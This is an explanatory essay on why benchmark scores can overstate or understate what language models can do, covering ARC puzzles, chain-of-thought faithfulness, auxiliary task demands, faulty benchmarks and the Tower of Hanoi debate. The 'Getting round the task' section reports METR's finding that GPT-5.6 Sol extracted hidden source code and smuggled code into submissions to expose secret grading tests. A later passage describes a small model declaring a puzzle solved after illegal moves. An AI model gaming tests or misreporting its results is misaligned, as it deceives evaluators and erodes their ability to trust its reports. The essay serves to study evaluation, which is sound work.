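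If models rely on the numbers used to encode the puzzles, replacing those numbers with symbols should lower their accuracy. Beger and colleagues tested this in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2, replacing 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, and so on. On the original ARC puzzles, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 16.8% and 13.5%. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so part of GPT-5.2's score depended on the familiar encoding. But it still solved about two-thirds of the original puzzles when they were encoded with symbols.

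A model can also use a rule that works on only some grids, and a test with only a few grids may not reveal this. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of individual grids right, but each model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model solved every grid in some puzzles and none in the others, a score of 63.5% on grids would mean a perfect result on 63.5% of puzzles. If it had the same independent chance on every grid, it would get all ten right on only about 1% of puzzles. The results fall between these extremes, so the models solve some puzzles consistently and many others only partly. Partial success could come from a shortcut that works on some of the grids, or from occasional errors in applying the right rule. A model that uses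 the right rule but makes an error on 10% of grids would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, so their results don't show how the strongest commercial models would perform.

### What can a chain of thought confirm?

A model's explanation is most useful when it reveals a bad method. If a model writes that it will delete the colour with the highest code number, the evaluator knows what to test next. An explanation that describes a sound method is harder to interpret, because the model may have written it after reaching the answer some other way.

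Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule a model stated would produce the grid it gave. With text input, the rule did so in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the grids. It doesn't establish that the rule came first, since a model that found the grid by a shortcut could still describe it accurately. The rules also varied when the researchers gave each model the same 48 test grids three times. A model's rule received the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases.

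A stronger test is to alter the explanation and see whether the answer changes. Fodor cites an experiment in which researchers inserted a mistake near the start of a chain of thought. On seven of eight tasks, the model gave the same final answer more than 60% of the time. He takes this as evidence that much of the written reasoning justifies an answer the model had already reached. But a model that corrected the mistake would also give the same answer, so the evaluator needs to read what it wrote after the error.

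In one experiment, training a Llama model with a chain of thought raised its accuracy on an arithmetic task from 79% to 95%. Replacing the steps with meaningless filler lowered accuracy only to 94%, so the content of the steps explained very little of the improvement on that task. The content may matter much more on a longer problem, where each step depends on the last.

### Getting round the task

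A model that works with files and code can also get a right answer by exploiting the test. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had done this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In one software task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade it.

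METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
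| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly on three, fails honestly on three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are dropped and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether this length is above, at or below the model's time horizon.

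None of the three rules measures honest ability directly. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks that it may never have tried properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that the 11.3-hour figure put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Dropping the attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding outputs that aren't directed at the task, and has the same weakness. Here it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can obtain a passing mark. Finding an exploit may take considerable skill, but not the skill the task was designed to test.

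METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again would give a better measurement, because only a model that could do the work without the exploit should still succeed. Changing the instructions might also help, since METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

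### Is a reliable heuristic a capacity?

Fodor uses such evidence to argue that benchmark success doesn't show general competence. A score is useful only if it predicts how a model will do on related tasks. He points out that developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, and that few benchmark designers check whether high scores predict anything else. When researchers alter the questions, accuracy often falls. He concludes that models learn superficial rules of thumb that usually work, instead of the structure of the problems.

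The first part of the argument is convincing. The inference models of 2019 scored high on MNLI but could barely tell who had paid whom. The second part is weaker because some of the evidence shows only that models work differently from people. On GPQA, a difficult science test, experts scored four times as high as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as high on easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both sets. Fodor takes this as a sign that the models may rely on superficial heuristics, but it could equally mean that what makes a question hard for people doesn't make it hard for a model.

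He also extended his conclusion to reasoning models such as o3, although he acknowledged in February 2025 that they were too new for much independent testing. Later results don't fit his description very well. o3 stated the intended rule for nearly three-quarters of its correct ConceptARC grids, and GPT-5.2 kept most of its ARC score without the numbers. These models do use shortcuts, but that doesn't appear to explain most of their success on these puzzles.

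A more basic reply is that a heuristic that works reliably is itself a capacity. People who do long division by a memorized procedure still count as able to divide. Yetman makes a related point about the claim that language models only retrieve approximate matches from memory. To match something new, he argues, a system has to represent the features that the new thing shares with what the system has already seen. His example is a translator that knows the French for "kitten" and compares words by their pairs of adjacent letters. Given the new word "kitty", it finds three shared pairs and correctly answers *chaton*.

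But the same translator would get "kitchen" wrong. That word also shares three letter pairs with "kitten" (ki, it and en), so the translator would again answer *chaton*. It has a capacity to match words by spelling, which would look like a capacity to translate on a test containing only words like "kitten" and "kitty". Whether a heuristic supports a broader claim depends on how well it works without the accidental pattern.

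By that standard, the word-overlap shortcut fails badly. It was right in 89% of the MNLI training examples to which it applied, but it can't distinguish "the actor paid the judge" from "the judge paid the actor". Gemini's rule for "inside and outside" does much better, since it should work for closed shapes of any size or outline. The rule isn't fully correct, because it removes only cells that touch the outside area, so a solid three-by-three block outside the shape would lose its border and keep its middle cell. Still, it would be odd to conclude from that error that Gemini had no grasp of the concept.

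## When does a wrong answer have a cause other than poor reasoning?

Wrong answers can mislead an evaluator too. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers doubt wrong answers far less often than right ones, and suspect this is because researchers don't want to treat models as people. They find that wish reasonable but don't think it justifies taking failures at face value, because a model can also be "wrong for the wrong reasons".

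Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of blaming a wrong answer on poor reasoning when it has another cause. It happens when an experimenter gives a model less help than people got with the same task, or builds a task out of steps that are trivial for people but not for a model. The two authors don't count how often researchers make this mistake, so their claim about the field is an impression. But they discuss real experiments, and some of the results changed when other researchers reran the tests under different conditions.

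A demand counts as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. An animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because it doesn't care about the mark. A bilingual child may miss a word in one language because the other language interferes. A student may get a sum wrong in her head but solve it on paper. A language model's closest equivalent to paper is its chain of thought, and limits on the length of that chain can also cause failures.

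The published version of their paper defines competence by "fair testing conditions", where an earlier draft had "ideal conditions". Conditions are fair if auxiliary factors don't obstruct the mechanism behind the capacity. To apply this definition, an evaluator has to know where the capacity ends and the auxiliary factors begin, which is often disputed.

### Asking a model about a sentence

Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a model follows the English rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb. She can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, 1 or 2. If she can see the model's probabilities, she can instead multiply the probabilities of the tokens in each sentence and check whether the grammatical sentence is more likely.

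*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared using a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. It tested six models, including three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, pick the more plausible of two words, and judge grammar, either one sentence at a time or in pairs. Using the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The models' answers agreed less with their own probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

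To answer the linguist's question, a model has to understand it, compare the two sentences and report the result as a number. A model can write grammatical English without doing any of this. Hu and Levy conclude that researchers can't tell whether a model has learned a rule of grammar from its failure to answer such questions, although others had drawn large conclusions from these failures. Solved examples might have narrowed the gap, but Hu and Levy gave the models none. Their preferred method, measuring the model's probabilities, is also often unavailable. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities they would have needed for one of its newer models.

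Older children cope with awkward questions better than younger ones, and larger models might too. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested this on 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared a model's answers to questions with the probabilities it assigns to text, as Hu and Levy had. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing from supplied answers. They call the difference in performance between the harder and easier formats the demand gap.

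The gap tended to shrink as models got larger on all four tasks, although on three of them it hardly changed within the Pythia family. Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on two of the tasks at ten points during its training, and it succeeded earlier in the easier format. Researchers who use only the harder format may therefore overestimate how large a model must be, or how long it must train, before an ability appears.

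Guessing may explain part of this gap. One trick question says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The easier format checks only whether the model gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3. A model that chose at random would therefore be right half the time in this format, but it would almost never write "$1.50" by itself. The difference between 50% and nearly zero would look like a hidden ability, and it would shrink in models that could solve the problem. Hu and Frank report that their small models only slightly preferred the right answers to the tempting ones, which is roughly what guessing would produce.

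The grammar results don't have this problem, because guessing scores 50% in both formats. Outside the Pythia and OLMo families, the gap still shrank as models got larger, so these results are better evidence that awkward questions hide what small models can do. An easier format usually lowers the slip rate, but an evaluator has to check that it hasn't also raised the guess rate.

### Letters inside tokens

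Around 2024, popular chatbots often said that "strawberry" contains two r's. A person can look at the word and count three, but a language model doesn't receive the letters. If the software splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the network receives three code numbers, one for each piece. The number for "berry" doesn't show that the piece contains two r's. The model has to have learned that from other text, such as passages where somebody spelled the word out.

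A model may miscount the letters in a word because it lacks information about the spelling or because it counts badly. To find out which, an evaluator can put spaces between the letters, so that each letter usually becomes a separate token, or ask how often "red" appears in a list of ten colours. If the model gets these right and fails only on the unbroken word, it can probably count. If it also miscounts the colours, the way words are split into tokens doesn't explain the failure. Tokenization also explains little when a model correctly spells out s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y and then reports two r's, because the letters are by then in the text from which it predicts its answer.

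### When memorised answers get in the way

A model may also have learned a sound method that another process inside the network overrides. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference. Their main example comes from work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock.

Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on sums like this and examined the computations inside them. A network memorised the sums in its training set and also developed a general method that works for any pair of numbers. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the memorised answers could still cause errors on new sums after the general method had formed. The network's results did not fully improve until a later "cleanup" phase of training removed the memorised answers.

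A network's raw output for each possible answer is the sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose the general method adds 3 to the total for the right answer, while leftover memorisation adds 4 to the total for a wrong one. The network then gives the wrong answer even though the general method worked correctly. Without the memorisation, it would give the right one.

Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that interference shows only that the competence is fragile. They reply that researchers can separate the general method from whatever interferes with it, so the method exists even when it doesn't show in the output. This describes the network convincingly, but it uses the word "can" too loosely. Before researchers removed the memorised answers, perhaps no prompt would have made the network add new numbers reliably. Removing the answers changes the network's internal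 numbers, which makes it a different model by Harding and Sharadin's convention. It may be more accurate to say that the network contained a working method for addition but could not yet add.

It is also unclear how often this happens in large language models, since Nanda's networks were tiny and did only one task. A language model that answers 63 when asked for 25 + 38 in base 9 might have learned the base-9 method but had its result overridden by the more familiar base-10 answer. But a model that had never learned base 9 would probably also answer 63, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model had learned the method.

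### Comparing models with people who had practised

In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys", so one subject-verb pair is nested inside the other. Linguists use such sentences to test whether a speaker follows the structure of a sentence or just matches each verb to a nearby noun.

*Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that models gave to the right and wrong verb forms. The English models made almost no errors on the inner verb in simpler sentences, such as "holds" in "The keys that the man holds". But when a phrase such as "near the cabinet" came between that verb and its subject, their accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. For the GPT-2 models, this happened only when a singular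 subject stood between two plural nouns, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". People had scored above 50% on such sentences, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of syntax was brittle compared with humans'.

The human results came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). Over two sessions of 270 sentences each, 61 Italian psychology students read sentences one word at a time and reported whether each contained an error. Every session began with 40 practice sentences, and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. The models got only the sentences, without instructions, practice or feedback.

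Andrew Lampinen (2024) gave models practice closer to what the students had. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reports that Lampinen tested the language model Chinchilla in two sizes, 7 and 70 billion parameters, with either two or eight example sentences in the prompt. With two examples, the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on some of the more complex sentences. The larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the models also did well on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

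Examples alone may not explain the reversal, because Lampinen also used models larger than GPT-2, whose biggest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. The improvement from two examples to eight is better evidence that the examples helped, since the models stayed the same. Two examples could hardly teach a model English grammar, so they probably made clear what kind of text to continue.

The conditions were unfair to people in another way. The students saw each word for a quarter of a second, followed by a quarter-second blank, and couldn't go back. A language model has the whole sentence available when it predicts the verb. Lappin attributes people's trouble with complex sentences to limited memory, which Chomsky would have counted as performance. If we excuse the GPT-2 models because they had no examples, we should also excuse the students because they couldn't reread. Lampinen's result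 removes a reason to think people handle nested sentences better than models, but it doesn't show that models know more grammar.

Lakretz and colleagues used probabilities, as Hu and Levy recommend, so a method can remove the demands of a question and still leave out help that a model needs.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

Deciding what counts as auxiliary is harder when critics and defenders disagree about what a task requires. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates letter puzzles. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, the expected answer for i j k l is i j k m, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In harder puzzles, the second string might have doubled letters or run backwards, so the solver had to adapt the rule.

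GPT-3 scored higher than the students overall, mostly because it did better on the simpler puzzles, and both tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle. The solver had to write the answer, so a guess had almost no chance of being right. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve unfamiliar analogies without training on them.

The alphabet is extremely common in training text, even if the puzzles combined its letters in new ways, so Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) shuffled it. One shuffled alphabet from this debate begins x y l k w b f z t n j. If x y l k changes to x y l w, replacing k with the next letter, then b f z t should change to b f z n. A model that fell back on the ordinary alphabet would answer b f z u. The models did worse on shuffled alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models had no general competence at analogy. Damian Hodel and Jevin West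 reported a similar drop on shuffled-alphabet puzzles that also moved letters two places instead of one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count along the list to find each letter's position, and that language models are known to count badly. A failure might then have nothing to do with analogy. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. It used code to find the letters' positions, without any hint that it should, and did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse than people.

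The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in ways other than access to code. Without code, GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while with code it typically reasoned step by step first. The version with code also ran at temperature 1 instead of 0, and when a response gave no definite answer, Webb and colleagues generated new ones until one did. The improvement could have come from the code, the written steps, or both. They do not describe a version of GPT-4 that could write out its steps but not run code, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

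*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether GPT models could name the letter after, or before, a given one in a shuffled alphabet. Their accuracy was generally quite high. This counts against the simplest version of the counting explanation, because for a one-place change, a solver can find the letter in the list and read the one next to it.

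The check doesn't rule out every version, though. To solve the puzzle above, a careful solver might use six comparisons to confirm that x y l k and b f z t are both runs in the new alphabet, then identify the change and apply it, for a total of eight steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would complete all eight only 66% of the time. It could understand the rule perfectly and pass a test of single letters, yet still fail about a third of the puzzles.

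Some of GPT-4's answers suggest that it often did find a rule. Its correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation, and 46% of its wrong ones followed a different but valid rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found that 39% of people's wrong answers did the same. As with the calculator and the twenty-digit sums, the result with code supports a claim only about GPT-4 with its tool. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people don't need to write code to solve these puzzles. Millière and Rathkopf would not count that difference against GPT-4. They consider it a bias, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, to deny a system competence merely because its method isn't the human one. They look instead at how general the method is.

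### When is a demand really auxiliary?

Some developmental psychologists doubt that we can separate a capacity from the other factors that affect performance. An infant of about nine months who has repeatedly found a toy in one place, A, will often reach for A again after watching someone hide the toy at B. Jean Piaget thought that infants this young did not yet fully understand hidden objects. Later researchers blamed weak memory or poor control of reaching rather than a lack of understanding. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith objected to this division in *A Dynamic Systems Approach to the Development of Cognition and Action* (1994). In their view, an infant has no knowledge of objects separate from looking, remembering and reaching. The infant's knowledge consists of how these work together in a particular situation.

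The objection applies to some of the cases above. If the question is whether a model knows the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, keeping two subjects in memory is an auxiliary demand. If the question is whether it can process nested sentences, keeping two subjects in memory is much of what that means. The same factor can be auxiliary to one claim and part of another:

| Source of the failure | Auxiliary if the claim is about | Part of the capacity if the claim is about |
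|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about grammar | Writing grammatical sentences | Judging and correcting other people's sentences |
| Knowing the letters inside a token | Counting | Spelling |
| Keeping two subjects in memory | Knowing the agreement rule | Processing nested sentences |
| Finding the next letter in a shuffled alphabet | Noticing what changed | Applying a familiar rule to unfamiliar material |

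The analogy dispute in the last row has been hard to settle because the two sides mean different things by analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues asked whether models notice abstract relations, while Lewis and Mitchell asked whether that ability carries over to unfamiliar material. Someone who can't find the next letter in a new alphabet hasn't fully carried it over. Millière and Rathkopf require a demand to be conceptually independent of the capacity, but that requirement doesn't decide which meaning to use.

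Millière and Rathkopf also suggest classifying a failure by its cause. If the part that failed normally explains the system's success, the failure counts against the capacity. If another part failed, the demand was auxiliary for that system, even if it is trivial for people. This would help with the shuffled alphabets if researchers knew which parts of the network find the rule and which look up the letters, but an evaluator who sees only answers doesn't know that.

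The linguist Roni Katzir, by contrast, blames every failure on a lack of competence. Hu and Levy report his argument that a person who makes a grammatical error may correct it given more time, but extra time doesn't help a language model. They take him to mean that the network always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so distraction and fatigue can't explain its errors. But a calculator with a broken display also gives the same wrong output every time, and its arithmetic may be fine. The point about time is out of date, because many models now do better when they can write more before answering.

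On either position, an evaluator who blames a failure on an auxiliary factor should be able to say what would happen without that factor. If poor counting caused the failures on shuffled alphabets, a model that can reliably look up several letters in a row should do about as well as people. If it still fails, the counting explanation is wrong, at least for that model.

### Faults in the test itself

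Sometimes a flawed test marks a correct answer wrong. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software problem and runs tests on its fix. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. Suppose a model has to add an error message for when a customer orders a negative quantity, but the test accepts only one exact wording, which the bug report never mentions. A model that fixes the bug with a different, equally clear message would fail.

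The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because models often failed them. Those problems were 27.6% of the benchmark, which implies about 500 in total, so the known faults affect at least 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. On a faulty problem, this can reverse the usual meaning of the marks, because a model that remembers the original repair may reproduce the wording the test requires, while one that works out its own correct repair fails.

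Mathematics has clearer standards of correctness, but its benchmarks contain errors too. In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, its set of very difficult problems, to address errors in 42% of them. An error in a problem doesn't always make the official answer wrong, but when it does, a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Such errors are hard to catch because few people can solve the problems well enough to check them.

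Faults like these cause a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, five of which have tests that no correct solution can pass. A model that solves half of the other 95 will fail about 52 problems, about a tenth of them because of the faulty tests. A model that solves 90 of the 95 will fail ten, and half of those failures will be due to the faulty tests rather than poor reasoning.

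OpenAI began its audit with the problems that strong models keep missing, which is a sensible place to start. However, an audit of failures finds mainly the errors that make scores too low. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to go unnoticed because they produce passes. Correcting only the errors found among failures will therefore tend to make models look better than they are.

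## How much room to work should a model be given?

Even a test with a correct answer key can make a model look weak if the model has to answer immediately. When a model can write out its steps, it often correctly answers questions it would otherwise get wrong. Deciding how much room is fair is harder, and sometimes evaluators specifically want to measure how well a model can do long work.

### Why answering at once is a handicap

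Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel and passes its results to the next. If each step of a calculation depends on the one before, the network has to do the steps in successive layers, and it has no more layers for a long problem than for a short one.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the prompt lists a series of swaps. This is a simple finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed number of states as it receives inputs. A model might track ten swaps before it answers, but it has the same number of layers for tracking ten thousand. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit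 of fixed depth can solve however long the input. Tracking the ball is outside this class if a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true.

Written steps get round the limit because the network runs again for every token, with its earlier output as part of the input. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, it only ever has to process one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, depending on the number of steps:

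| Steps written for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for 1,000 tokens) | Slightly more at best, and still not whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

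The limits hold for any weights a transformer might have. The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer and show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it can't predict how many swaps a particular model will handle. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. A model's failure on a long sequential problem that it had to answer at once is therefore weak evidence that it can't solve the problem in steps.

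### What happens when models get more room?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues got models to write out steps by putting worked solutions in the prompt, and Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got the same effect by asking for an answer "step by step". Millière and Rathkopf cite both as evidence that a model can have abilities that don't show when it has to answer directly. Kojima's result is the clearer evidence, because a worked solution may teach the method, whereas "step by step" contains no information about the problem.

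Later researchers controlled the amount of reasoning more precisely. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then applied a method they call budget forcing. Software cuts the reasoning short by inserting the marker that ends it, or prolongs the reasoning by blocking that marker and inserting the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to finish, but after "Wait" it recounts and finds three.

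Forcing the model to continue raised its accuracy on AIME24 from 50% to 56.7%, which is only two more of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found almost no effect on AIME24 with a smaller model. Inserting "Wait" once raised its accuracy from 44.9% to 45.6%, a gain about the size of the stated error.

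More reasoning can also make answers worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that on questions about what other people know or believe, models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Capping the reasoning reduced the failures, so the extra text probably caused some of them, though harder questions might also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. On the logic benchmark LogiQA2, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length did worse than ordinary instruction-trained ones. The largest reasoning budget may not be the best, so an evaluator looking for a model's best performance has to try several.

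A written chain gives a model both extra computation and somewhere to record its results. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a model that can do extra computation without writing more text. The middle four of its eight layers can run many times before it produces each token. When they run 32 times, the text passes through the equivalent of 132 layers.

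With the same weights, this model solved none of the GSM8K school problems when the block ran once and 34.8% when it ran 32 times. The prompts included worked examples in both cases, so written steps alone were not enough. The zero may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because the block ran about 32 times on average during training and the model had hardly ever used a single pass. A fairer comparison is with a twin model that Geiping and colleagues trained to use a single pass. At the same early point in training, the twin solved 1.8% of the problems and the repeating model 9.0%.

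Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the effect by asking a model to fill the gap in a sentence. Somebody making lamps from glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favours "jars", which is wrong, and after more it favours "glow sticks". They conclude that the model could always solve the problem and lacked only computation. One changed answer on a question with two options is weak evidence for that. On Winogrande, the benchmark the sentence comes from, the model's accuracy rose only from 49.4% with one repetition to 59.4% with 32, and guessing would score 50%. The GSM8K results support the conclusion much better, because a guess there is almost never right.

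### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that extra room stops helping once a problem is complex enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
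- **Checker Jumping:** swap the red and blue checkers on a row with one empty space.
- **River Crossing:** get pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

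The researchers compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, with ordinary versions of the same models. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

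On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better, even when the ordinary ones could spend the same number of tokens on repeated attempts. On the hardest puzzles, every model scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, the models' accuracy mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

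The models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the collapse they got shorter, even though most models were well below their limit. The drop was clearest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

Including a procedure for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt didn't help either, and the models collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a procedure should be easier than inventing one. But the Tower of Hanoi procedure is famous, so the models may have already learned it, in which case supplying it added nothing. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, which is less well known. The procedure they supplied for it, however, consists only of trying possible moves and backing up when they lead nowhere. The model still had to search for the solution, so that result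 is little evidence about how well models follow prescribed steps.

### Replies and replications

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its clearest point is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had marked models as failing it. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size, which understates the problem. But they are right that the collapse at three pairs doesn't depend on the dropped cases.

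Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens, which is within the 64,000 limit, but 13 take 81,910. Shojaee and colleagues have also removed the larger sizes. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen admits that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models stop early by choice. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

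A model that stops by choice should leave a list of moves that is correct but unfinished. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed to solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows a similar failure by a small Qwen model with seven disks. The model makes 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, continues to move 63 of the required 127, and declares the puzzle solved.

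Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen doesn't say how many trials there were and concedes that there were too few. An earlier version of the reply also overestimated how much text the models needed to write. The larger problem is that the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in defending their decision not to allow tools.

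Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, would solve 10 disks only 36% of the time. But the errors in the Apple experiment don't look like a constant risk per move. A first error around move 50 suggests an error rate of roughly 2%. At that rate, a model would solve five disks (31 moves) only about half the time, whereas Claude was almost perfect.

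Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire solution for 10, because the top 10 disks have to move first. If Claude was following that solution, it failed on moves it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. Something about the larger puzzle made each move less reliable, and neither the output limit nor a constant chance of error on each move explains that.

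Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is good evidence that the output limit was not the main cause, although the new format also made the model work out where it was in the solution at every request. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse. They kept writing at length and mostly made legal moves, but they kept returning to earlier positions.

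Gemini did well on solvable versions of River Crossing. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, but it reliably solved 100 pairs with a boat for four. The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Since Gemini could produce nearly 200 correct moves in a row when each trip repeated the last, length alone can't explain its failures in the Tower of Hanoi. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may not fail at the same puzzle sizes.

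### What did each version measure?

The two sides were partly arguing about different abilities:

| Version of the test | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Write a program for 15 disks | Knowing the method, perhaps from memory |
| List every move for 8 to 10 disks | Knowing the method and carrying it out for hundreds of moves |
| List every move with the Tower of Hanoi procedure supplied | Carrying out the method |
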